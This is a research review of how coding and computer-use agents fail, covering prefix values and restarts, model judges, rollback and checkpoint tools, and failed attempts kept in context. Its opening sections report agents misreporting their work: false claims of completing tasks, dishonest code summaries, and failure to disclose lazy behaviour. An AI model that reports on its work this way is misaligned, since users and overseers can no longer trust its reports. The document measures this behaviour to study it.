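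Inaccurate self-reports by agents can become less common even as they make up a larger share of all problems. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real coding sessions and counted the problems that developers objected to. The overall rate of problems fell over time, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. If, for example, problems fell from 10 to 5 per 100 sessions while the share of inaccurate self-reports rose from 20% to 30%, those reports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 sessions.

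### Measurements in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It includes two relevant measurements.

A classifier searched training episodes for cases where the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Other recent models had rates between 0.16% and 0.30%. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

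The second comes from about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which one Claude model tested another and a Claude model also scored the results. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than earlier models did. However, Anthropic found it broadly similar to recent models on other measures of misleading users, including failure to disclose its own bad or lazy behaviour. Failure to disclose is the measure closest to admitting a mistake, so Mythos 5.1 may be no better than recent models at admitting its errors. Anthropic also acknowledges that the simulations include few very long runs, where an agent has more time to build on an early mistake.

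The results depend heavily on the test. The same training classifier flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.46% of episodes. But Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that in another test Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries of its code in 65.2% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. Both results favour the newer models, but neither measures how often they misreport errors in ordinary use.

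The 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 does not contradict the 37.2% that Yang and colleagues found, because they counted any unsupported claim in a report on real work, while Anthropic counted only clear contradictions on training tasks. Anthropic has since released a newer version of the model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). To measure how often its own agent hides mistakes, a team could take runs that contain a known, unrepaired error and count how many of the final reports mention it.

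## Finding the point of no return by restarting a run from each step

Annotators must rely on judgment to locate the point of no return in a failed run, because the transcript shows only one continuation from each step. A language model's choices are partly random, so the same agent might have succeeded if restarted from the same step. An agent that had no chance of success after step 10 can leave a very similar transcript to one that was only unlucky at step 40.

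How wrong a step looks is also a poor measure of how much it harms the run. An agent that mistypes a command and corrects it on the next step has done almost no harm. An agent that reads a relevant file, draws the wrong conclusion and never reconsiders may fail the task as a result, even though reading the file was sensible.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced this judgment with an experiment. They took failed runs by coding agents, rebuilt the files as they stood after a given step, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded.

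### Prefix values

The prefix value is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given step with its remaining budget:

V(hₜ) = P(success | hₜ, B − t steps left)

Here hₜ is the task and everything the agent has done and seen up to step t, and B is the step limit, which was 100 in this study. The prefix value starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and is zero by the end of a failed run.

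The value drop at step t is Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop. Suppose the prefix value starts at 0.6 and is 0.6, 0.2, 0.3 and 0 after steps 1 to 4. The drops are 0, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, which add up to the total fall from 0.6 to 0. Step 2 is the decisive step, and step 3 is a partial recovery.

A loss is sudden if the largest drop is at least half the total of all drops, ignoring any rises, and gradual otherwise. In the example, the share is 0.4/0.7, or 57%, so the loss is sudden. Shen and colleagues, who call the two types "cliffs" and "erosion", calculate this share from a smoothed curve that can only fall. Without smoothing, random dips in the estimates would count as losses, but smoothing also hides real recoveries, which they found in two runs.

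To rebuild the state at a given step, a program starts a fresh copy of the task's environment and repeats the agent's recorded commands in order. It compares each output and the changed files with the record, and discards the run if anything differs. The replay matched the record for 70 of 94 runs. Most of the others differed because they had printed something unrepeatable, such as a random token. Once the state is rebuilt, the agent receives its original messages up to that step and continues from there. The benchmark's tests determine whether it succeeded.

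Testing every step thoroughly would take too much computation, so the researchers first ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. When the success rate fell sharply between two of these steps, they tested the steps in between. They ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop.

### How many failed restarts show that a run is lost

Eight failures in a row are not enough to show that a run is lost. An agent with a 15% chance of success would fail eight times in a row about 27% of the time, but 24 times in a row only about 2% of the time.

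Shen and colleagues use the Wilson upper bound, which gives roughly the highest success rate that is still compatible with the results. If none of n restarts succeeds, the one-sided 95% bound is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.645

If all 8 restarts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.71/10.71, or about 0.25. If all 24 fail, it is 2.71/26.71, or about 0.10. The study counts a run as lost when the bound is below 0.15, which takes more than 8 straight failures; 24 are enough. A single success in 24 restarts raises the bound to about 0.17, so the run would not count as lost.

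The point of no return is the first step from which the prefix value stays close to zero. All 47 runs in the main experiment had a step that passed the test with 24 restarts, but the procedure did not test every later step as strictly. In four runs, the supposed point of no return came before the decisive step, which should be impossible if the value stayed near zero.

In one of the four cases, the study placed the point of no return at step 76, but all eight restarts from step 96 succeeded. The agent had apparently recovered by then, but it reached the step limit before it could finish. Even when the statistics are sound, "no return" is slightly too strong, because a run with a 10% chance of recovery will sometimes recover.

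### A harmless-looking search

In one run, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library matplotlib. It confirmed the bug, and at step 5 it read the code for the class `SubFigure`. Of 32 continuations from that point, 9 succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided that another class, `GridSpec`, must handle the spacing and ran a `find` command to look for it, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded.

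If step 6 had made no difference, all nine successes would have fallen on the earlier side only about once in 1,000 times. The study looked for the largest drop in each run, which weakens this evidence somewhat, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

The search did not change any files. The agent made its first edit at step 23, and the first explicit error signal came at step 31. But by step 6 the agent was no longer open to the right explanation. A person could have taken over at that point and fixed the bug, and perhaps a better model could have too. A point of no return is therefore specific to an agent and its step limit, and does not mean that the task has become impossible.

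Three model judges put the mistake at step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. A fourth chose step 49, a test run that passed.

### Sudden and gradual losses

The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, with its extended reasoning switched off. It attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each and succeeded in 68% of attempts. It solved 77 of the tasks every time and 28 of them never. Shen and colleagues took the failed runs they studied from the 21 tasks that it solved two to six times. On a task the agent never solves, the prefix value starts near zero, so no step can lower it much.

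Of the 47 failed runs, 17 lost their chance of success suddenly and 30 lost it gradually. In one gradual case, an agent working on the mathematics library SymPy came to believe that a function called `cancel()` was introducing invalid values. It succeeded in 6 of 8 continuations from step 5. Its chances shrank over the next twenty or so steps as it pursued this idea, and by step 28 the run was lost.

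The decisive step usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. The point of no return came a median of 6 steps after the decisive step. Steps that only read something made up 81% of decisive steps and 75% of all steps, so reading was not especially dangerous, and the damage seems to have come from what the agent concluded.

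Restarting a run from each step does not reliably identify the exact decisive step. In simulations based on the measured curves, the procedure found the right step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. When the chance of success falls gradually, several small drops may be close in size, and there may be no useful answer to which step ruined the run.

### What model judges marked instead

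Four OpenAI models read the same 47 transcripts and marked the earliest mistake in each. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human annotator did the same for 30 of the transcripts. All six also read ten successful runs without knowing that those runs had succeeded.

| Reader | Before the largest drop | At the drop | After it | After the point of no return | "No mistake" | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
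| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (30 runs) | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Human (30 runs) | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 1 of 10 |

The four OpenAI judges named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers, and all seven came from three runs. This makes the judges look worse than they are, because the measured step is uncertain enough that even a perfect judge would often have disagreed with it.

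A more direct test is to check whether the agent's chances of success fell at the step a judge marked. There was no measured fall at 107 of the 162 marked steps (66%). The test probably missed some small losses, since the researchers aimed for only 16 continuations on each side of the step. It would miss a true fall from 50% to 40% about a third of the time. But only 9 of the 162 steps showed a drop of 20 percentage points or more.

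In one run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, none of the four judges found a mistake. But by step 19, the agent's chance of success had fallen from good to almost zero. Seven of eight fresh attempts at the task succeeded.

The human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 were more careful than the GPT-6 judges, in that they rarely flagged a successful run. But they were not clearly better at finding the step where the agent's chances of success fell. The chances did not fall at 5 of the 10 tested steps that the human had flagged, or at 9 of the 12 that Claude had flagged.

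### Restarting at the measured point

Shen and colleagues also calculated how much the curves would help someone decide when to abandon a run. They define the restart point as the first step where starting over with only the remaining steps is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. Restarting there would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower it to between 0.36 and 0.41.

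This comparison favours the curves because it assumes that a method based on them never restarts a run that was going to succeed, while the judges restart successful runs as often as they flagged them. On failed runs alone, restarting at GPT-6.1 Sol's label would succeed 32% of the time, slightly more often than restarting at the measured point (29%). The judge's main weakness is therefore that it also restarts runs that would have succeeded. Nobody could measure a full curve during a run, so the 0.57 estimates how much accurate information would help, not how well a working system would perform.

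The researchers then checked the prediction with real restarts. Thirty of the 47 runs had a restart point, and the researchers made eight fresh attempts from each, or 240 in all. These attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing without a restart.

In 13 of the 30 runs, however, the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same, so any difference between them is noise. In those runs, fresh attempts succeeded 26% of the time, against 27% for continuing. In the other 17 runs, 66 of 136 fresh attempts succeeded (49%), against about 25% for continuing. Restarting partway through a run therefore helped more than the overall figures indicate. The 25% may be slightly too low, because the study chose steps where the estimate for continuing was low, partly by chance.

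### A second agent, and the limits of the method

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that solved 34% of the tasks. Of its 60 failed runs, 20 had sudden losses and 40 had gradual ones. The decisive step again came early, at a median of 27% of the way through the run, and the four judges named that step in 14 of 240 answers. Restarting at the measured point raised expected success by only 5 percentage points, because a weaker agent gains less from a fresh start.

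The second agent also ran out of steps in 58% of its continuations, above the 35% limit the researchers had set. They therefore treat these runs as confirming the results about judges but not the results about restarts.

The step limit affects the main agent too, though less. A continuation from step 80 has only 20 steps left, so a late loss may mean only that the agent ran out of steps. For ten of the main agent's runs, the researchers allowed the full 100 steps after every restart. The decisive step moved later in four of these runs and earlier in none.

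Both agents use small open models from one family with the same scaffold, and every task comes from one benchmark, so it is unclear whether stronger models also lose most tasks early and gradually. The method also needs an environment that a program can rebuild exactly, which rules out most work on live websites or with real people.

The number of continuations needed is another obstacle. Each curve took an average of 331, about 55 of them only to test the judges' labels. Someone who wants only the point of no return could skip much of the search for the decisive step. Even so, the method suits a study of a few dozen failures better than routine debugging.

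### Labelling the critical step by judgment

Most methods for locating errors still rely on judgment. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures by systems in which several agents share a task. They call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and continuing correctly from there, would turn the failure into a success, and they mark the earliest one in each failure. This resembles the restart experiment, except that three experts judged what would have happened after the replacement instead of carrying it out.

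Taken literally, the definition can also pick out a harmless error. Suppose an agent mistypes a command at step 3, corrects it at step 4 and settles on a false diagnosis at step 20. If it had avoided the typo and done everything right afterwards, it would have succeeded, so the typo counts as the earliest decisive mistake. A prefix value avoids this problem because it is based on how the agent usually continues, not on a perfect continuation.

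In practice, Zhang and colleagues' experts looked for the most serious mistake, which was partly subjective. Labelling took them about 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic method at the time found the labelled step in 14.2% of cases.

*AgentDebug* assumes that a single root-cause error spreads through later decisions until the task fails. It sorts errors by the part of the agent involved, such as memory, planning or action. *AgentRx* (2026) similarly looks for the first unrecoverable failure in a run, using human annotations as the standard. A single cause explains sudden losses well, but most of the losses Shen and colleagues measured were gradual.

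*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a program, TrajDebug, that accounts for errors the agent later repairs. The program lists possible errors and quotes the evidence for each, then checks whether the agent resolved the error and whether the error had lasting effects. A model then chooses the critical step from the remaining candidates. This filtering matters because many errors in failed runs do no lasting harm. In a sample of 50 failed runs, agents had repaired 205 of the 331 errors other than the critical one (62%), and another 22 had no consequences.

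Across seven sets of runs, TrajDebug found the human-labelled step 34.1% of the time on average, compared with 23.7% for AgentDebug's method. On coding runs of about 120 steps, TrajDebug found it 24.4% of the time. Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on customer-service tasks and somewhat less on code. Their agreement shows that people read a transcript in the same way, but it doesn't show that the agent's chance of success fell at the step they marked.

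### What the labels are still useful for

A label can help a developer understand a failure even if it doesn't mark the step where the chance of success drops. In the matplotlib run, the agent explained its wrong idea at step 17, so that step is a good place to start reading. Labels are also cheap. All the model judging in Shen and colleagues' main experiment cost $53.

Automatic methods are more dependable across many runs than for a single run. Zhang and colleagues' three methods usually missed the exact step, but on one system with several agents, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, which is enough for a team to decide which component to fix first.

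Diagnoses may also help an agent do better next time. Qi and colleagues gave TrajDebug's feedback to an agent built on GLM-5.1 and let it retry the tasks it had failed, which raised its average success rate from 78.1% to 88.9%. They did not test retrying without feedback, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempt. Feedback from a model that was simply asked to find the error raised the rate almost as much, to 87.3%.

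Their second test rules out that explanation. They gave the agent diagnoses collected from failures on a third of the tasks before it attempted the rest. The reported percentages amount to 10 more successes on 176 new tasks, a modest gain that could partly reflect ordinary variation between runs.

A label can also serve as a hypothesis to test. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes individual steps of a failed run, re-executes everything after them, and keeps the repairs that lead to success. *ProbeAgent* (2026) uses its explanation of a failure to design new tasks that should trigger the same problem. These targeted tests need far fewer runs than a full curve, but a single success after a changed step may be luck. Anyone using them should also re-execute the run several times with the step unchanged.

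## Undoing actions and returning to an earlier state

Shen and colleagues could return an agent to any step because they controlled its whole environment. An agent working on a live website or a shared computer has fewer ways to return to an earlier state, and most of them don't undo everything.

### Four ways back

Suppose an agent is editing a report in a shared folder and deletes the wrong section. The simplest remedy is to *undo* the deletion with ordinary actions, such as pressing Ctrl+Z or pasting the text back. The scaffold may also be able to *restore* a copy of the file that it saved earlier, or to *replay* the run by starting from the original file and repeating every action before the deletion. If the agent has already emailed the faulty report to a client, it can only *compensate*, for example by sending a correction.

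| Way back | What it needs | Where it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions | An action that reverses the effect, and an agent that knows what the earlier state was | Overwritten files with no copy, or commands with no inverse |
| Saved state | A complete copy from before the error, and permission to write it back | Payment services, live websites and other systems outside the scaffold's control |
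| Replay | A way to reset the environment, and the same response to the same actions every time | Live systems that nobody can reset; very long runs, where it costs too much |
| Compensation | A suitable counteraction, and the details of the original action | Effects with no remedy, such as a leaked secret |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version. A log of changes can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

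Restoring an earlier state exactly can erase work that other people have done since. In some of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, someone else had edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the saved copy erased that person's edits. Merging the versions preserved the later edits if they were in separate paragraphs from the agent's, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Dropping a database table that the agent had created could delete a row someone had since added, even though the database then looked just as it had before the agent acted.

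Even when no one else is involved, a replayed run can diverge from the original if a command depends on the network, as Dokme and colleagues note. Saved states can be used in fewer situations than replay. Sah and colleagues left them out of their comparison of recovery methods because they could not take a snapshot of a remote cloud or payment service.

Compensation has a long history in database systems. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the saga pattern, which splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating operation that reverses its effects. *SagaLLM* (2025) keeps the inputs and outputs of every operation because compensation may need them. Cancelling a booking, for instance, usually requires the booking number. *RAC* objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the inputs for the compensating operation, and that the model may make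 them up.

Many tools that agents use have effects that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes. Of the 203 tools not classed as read-only, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. When one of the researchers rated a sample of 148 tools with an AI system's help, the ratings matched these draft labels only 51% of the time, and most of the other ratings were less favourable than the labels.

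### Testing whether an agent can find its way back

Agents that use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard depend heavily on ordinary actions to undo what they have done, because many programs offer no other way back. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReTrace, a test of how well such agents can return to an earlier state. Its tasks come from OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows.

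The researchers record an agent completing a task, then replay its actions three times and keep the recording only if the task succeeds every time. Just 64.4% of the recordings passed, so replay is unreliable even on an isolated machine.

They then replay the recording up to an intermediate step, which becomes the target. The same model deliberately goes off course, usually for one step in the short version of the test and for up to five in the long one. The agent under test has a limited number of steps to get back. A program then carries out the remaining actions of the recording from wherever the agent ended up. The state counts as restored only if those actions still complete the task and the agent's final screenshot nearly matches the target.

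A matching screenshot is not enough to confirm that an agent has returned to an earlier state, because an action can change something that isn't on the screen. For example, the agent may have altered a hidden configuration file without changing the visible window. If a later action depends on that file, replaying the original actions will reveal the difference. Replay alone is not enough either, since the original actions may still succeed from a state that looks different from the target.

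When the two checks disagree, ReTrace counts the attempt as a failure. Human annotators agreed with that verdict in 81.2% of the disagreements they reviewed, so the test probably misses some successful restorations. ReTrace also did little better than GPT-5.4 as a judge. In 50 cases where the two disagreed, the annotators agreed with ReTrace 54% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.45).

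### How often agents go back

Bang and colleagues first let the agents continue from the error without telling them to go back. The table shows how often the agents restored the target state on OSWorld for each step limit.

| Model | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
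| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The three strongest results fell as the step limit rose, even though more steps should make it easier to return. This is probably because the agents were still trying to finish the task. An agent with two steps may have just enough time to reverse its last action, while an agent with ten can reverse it and then move on past the state it was meant to return to.

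An agent that clicks the wrong menu item can also recover well by reaching the right dialog box another way, but ReTrace gives no credit for this. The low figures therefore show that agents rarely return to an earlier state unprompted, but they don't show that agents rarely recover.

Giving the agents a screenshot of the target state and telling them to restore it raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average across the two benchmarks. Agents therefore have some ability to go back, but they seldom use it. However, agents given this instruction did not have to work out whether something had gone wrong or which state to return to, both of which are difficult.

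The gains were largest for the general-purpose models (Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen) and smallest for EvoCUA and UI-TARS, which had extra training for computer use. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken a model's ability to go back. This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from EvoCUA. In a check of different settings on the short version of the test, EvoCUA restored at most 4.4% of the states on OSWorld and 14% to 20% on the Windows tasks, while UI-TARS restored 27% to 32% on OSWorld. The models also differ in much more than their extra training, and each was tested on its own recordings, so the tests may not have been equally hard.

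### Whether going back improves the final result

Being able to restore an earlier state accurately would be useful. Bang and colleagues took 83 failed EvoCUA runs, rebuilt earlier states by replay, and let the agent try again up to five times from each. This worked better than restarting the task, whether the agent resumed from the step just before the error, a step chosen by a model, or even a random earlier step. The advantage was largest when the agent had only one or two attempts.

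In practice, agents have to restore an earlier state themselves. In a more realistic test, Qwen3.6-Plus monitored each run, flagged errors and chose a step to return to. The agent's own model then tried to restore the state at that step within ten steps before continuing the task.

| Model | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% ± 0.7 | 71.8% ± 1.5 | +1.5 |
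| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% ± 0.6 | 41.6% ± 4.1 | +2.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% ± 1.6 | 15.7% ± 0.7 | −1.5 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% ± 4.4 | 51.6% ± 2.5 | −3.3 |

Two models did slightly better and two slightly worse. With only two runs per condition, none of the changes clearly exceeds the normal variation between runs.

In a separate experiment with three runs each, Qwen3.5-9B improved under all four versions of the recovery instructions, by 0.8 to 4.9 points. Only the largest gain, from 39.4% ± 1.2 to 44.3% ± 1.9, stands out from the variation between runs, and as the best of four results, it may overstate the effect. It is also unclear how much of any gain came from returning to an earlier state, because the runs with recovery had a second model looking for errors and recovery steps did not count towards the agent's limit. A fairer comparison would tell the agent about the same errors and give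 it the same number of extra steps, but let it continue from its current state.

An imperfect restoration can also mislead the agent in two ways, according to Bang and colleagues. They call one *spurious perception*, in which the agent fixates on something that was not part of the target state. In one task, an agent had to right-align the text on a slide. After the attempted restoration, the mouse pointer happened to be over the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without first selecting the text.

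In a *state-tracking failure*, the agent assumes that the restoration worked when it did not. One agent had to change a document's font to Times New Roman, and in the target state the list of fonts was open. In the restored state, a terminal window covered the screen and the list was no longer visible, but the agent still scrolled down to look for the font. It is therefore worth checking that a restored state is the right one before the agent continues.

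### What a rollback leaves behind

A scaffold can always roll back the agent's context by cutting off its later part, but it can roll back the state of the world only in part, depending on what the agent did (*Revisable by Design*, 2026). Restoring a checkpoint cannot retract an email, as Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentRewind* that their rollback system restores the files in the agent's working folder but does not roll back network requests, calls to outside services or programs running elsewhere. If the folder is a git repository, the files return to their earlier state, but the repository's history keeps the agent's later commits.

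Rolling back the context without undoing these effects can lead the agent to repeat the actions that caused them. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, makes a mistake two steps later, and returns to a point before the payment. The supplier has the money, but the agent's restored context has no record of the payment, so the agent may pay again. An agent faces much the same problem when a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives.

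Sah and colleagues tested that second situation with newer models than those described earlier. When the scaffold simply repeated any call that returned an error, duplicate effects occurred in 65.6% of trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51.3% with GLM-5.2. The best remedy was to have the services recognize and ignore repeated requests. When all the services did this, there were no duplicates, and the agents completed 97.2% of the tasks they could do without the fault. With the original setup, in which only a few services had this protection, the agents completed 33.2% of those tasks.

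The same remedy is less dependable after a rollback. In Sah and colleagues' tests, a service recognized a repeated request by a key computed from the task, the tool and the exact arguments. A program that retries a call sends the same arguments, but a restored agent writes a new call. If it describes a payment first as "Invoice 114" and then as "Payment for invoice 114", the keys will differ. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents do produce different calls after a restoration, and that these calls get past duplicate detection. A sensible precaution is to keep a list of the agent's external actions where the rollback can't erase it, and to show it to the restored agent.

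Outside services could make rollback more complete. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that they accept an identifier for each task and be able to revert everything done under it. An agent's task may take hours, and the paper leaves open how long a service should keep the changes provisional. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found that only 27 of 435 works included a rollback mechanism, and even fewer could undo effects on outside systems.

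### Agents with an undo or checkpoint tool

Zhuang and colleagues gave coding agents two extra tools, one to list earlier checkpoints and one to return to a checkpoint with a note about what had gone wrong. They tested the tools on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden, ordered list of requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, it learned the first requirement it had failed.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
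|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Return to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The smaller model's gain over restarting was not statistically significant. In a more controlled comparison, the researchers took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and continued each one with and without the tools, starting from identical copies of its files and context. Agents completed 15 of the tasks with the tools and 4 without them.

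One task shows why an intermediate checkpoint can be better than a restart. An agent had to repair part of the astronomy library Astropy and then build a catalogue of image files, leaving six deliberately damaged files unchanged. After repairing the library, it ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. An agent without checkpoint tools tried to recreate them but could not match the originals. Another restarted 26 times, losing its library repairs each time, and never met all the requirements. The agent with checkpoint tools returned to just before it built the catalogue, which restored the six files and kept the repairs, and then completed the task.

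An agent's files and context have to be restored together. When GPT-5.4's context was restored but its files were not, the context no longer matched the files the agent had since changed. The success rate fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never returned to an earlier state.

Zhuang and colleagues don't report how often the agents used the tools. The agents also had help deciding when to use them, because after each rejected submission they received feedback on what was wrong and a prompt to choose between repairing their work and going back. The results show that a checkpoint tool can be valuable, but they don't show that agents know when to use it without such a prompt.

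*Planarian* (2026) let a model return to saved points in three games and reports scores 15 times as high in Mario and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and Minecraft. But these games signal when the player has died, so the model hardly has to judge when to go back. *TextQuests* (2025) is more demanding, because a player of a text adventure can make the game unwinnable without any warning. Agents could restore any earlier step. After 500 steps, this improved the results of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 10%, compared with 6% for the weaker Grok 3 Mini. In Spatial-Gym, by contrast, most of the stronger models did worse when they could undo actions.

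The best evidence on timing comes from Yu and colleagues. Their agents could request a rollback at any step, but the same model, acting as a reviewer, decided whether to grant it. The table covers 271 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. The first two columns of figures and the "own requests" column come from a version in which reviews took place only when the agent asked for them.

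| Model | Requests reviewed per task | Rollbacks per task | Success: no recovery method | Own requests | Fixed schedule | Both, with flexible timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 5.39 | 0.69 | 31.4% | 34.3% | 33.6% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.68 | 0.86 | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.31 | 0.73 | 70.1% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 79.7% |

The agents used the tool often, perhaps because a reminder about it followed every step. The reviewer rejected between 77% and 87% of their requests, but it had instructions to let the agent continue by default, so the rejections don't prove that the requests were wrong. Reviews at the agent's request worked no better than reviews on a fixed schedule, with a difference of at most three tasks out of 271. The agents' judgment about when to go back therefore seems to have added little.

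Combining requests with a flexible schedule gave the best result for two of the three models. But for DeepSeek-V3, combining requests with a fixed schedule gave 69.0%, less than either alone, so small differences between these versions may not mean much. All the versions also kept notes from earlier attempts, which could explain part of the improvement over agents with no recovery method.

None of these experiments directly measures whether an agent went back at the right moment. An evaluator could use restarts to compare the prefix value when the agent asks for a rollback with the value at the checkpoint. If the checkpoint's value is higher, the request was good. Making the same comparison at steps where the agent did not ask would show how many good opportunities it missed.

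## Keeping or removing failed attempts in the context

Whether an agent backtracks or continues after an error, the scaffold determines what the context contains about the failed attempt. A record of the attempt shows the agent what it has already tried and changed. But the record takes up space, and a model that reads its own mistakes may make more of them.

Suppose an agent is copying a customer list into a new system. Its first import command contains an option that doesn't exist, so the system rejects it. The second command copies half the customers and then stops with an error. The first failure changed nothing, so there is little reason to keep it in the context. But if the scaffold deletes the record of the second, the agent may start the import again and create hundreds of duplicates.

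The scaffold can *keep* the record as it is, *delete* the failed attempt, *summarise* it, *annotate* it, or *start afresh* with a new context.

### The case for keeping failures

Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, argues for keeping failed attempts in the context, drawing on experience with the general-purpose agent Manus. Ji objects to the common impulse to hide errors by cleaning up the record, retrying the action or resetting the model, because "Erasing failure removes evidence." According to Ji, a model that sees a failed action and its error message implicitly updates its beliefs and becomes less likely to try something similar. Ji calls leaving wrong turns in the context one of the most effective ways to improve an agent, but gives no measurements.

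Leaving the record alone also saves money. Model providers can reuse their processing of the start of a context as long as it stays identical. Ji reports that with Claude Sonnet, reused input cost $0.30 per million tokens and new input cost $3. Editing an old step makes everything after it count as new. If the edit is 60,000 tokens from the end, the next step costs about $0.18 for those tokens instead of about $0.02. That is affordable for an occasional edit but not for one at every step.

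The same essay also contains a reason for removing failed attempts. Ji warns that models imitate the behaviour in their context. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 CVs, for example, it often repeated similar actions whether or not they still made sense. An agent that imitates its earlier actions may also imitate the failed ones. To reduce imitation, Ji recommends slightly varying the wording and format of the record.

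### How earlier errors lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with a task made of easy steps. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole-number value between −99 and 99. In the main version, each turn names one word, and the model adds its value to a running total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth −12, the right answer is 28. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new value to its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake does not automatically make later answers wrong.

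Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, any drop since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

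Larger models overcame the problem of length but not self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but became less accurate as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to predict the likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

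Reasoning models did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or the scaffold may have helped by removing their reasoning from earlier turns. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

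It is unclear how much of this carries over to agents. All the words stay in the context, so a model can work out the total without relying on its earlier answers, but an agent that has overwritten a file cannot ignore its mistake in the same way. The wrong answers were also silent errors, because nothing in the context marked them as wrong. The experiment therefore does not test Ji's claim about failures that the agent can see.

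Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures by real agents. They estimate that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (general-assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks simulated in text). These estimates are rough, since the researchers searched for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may do that simply because it doesn't know a better approach.

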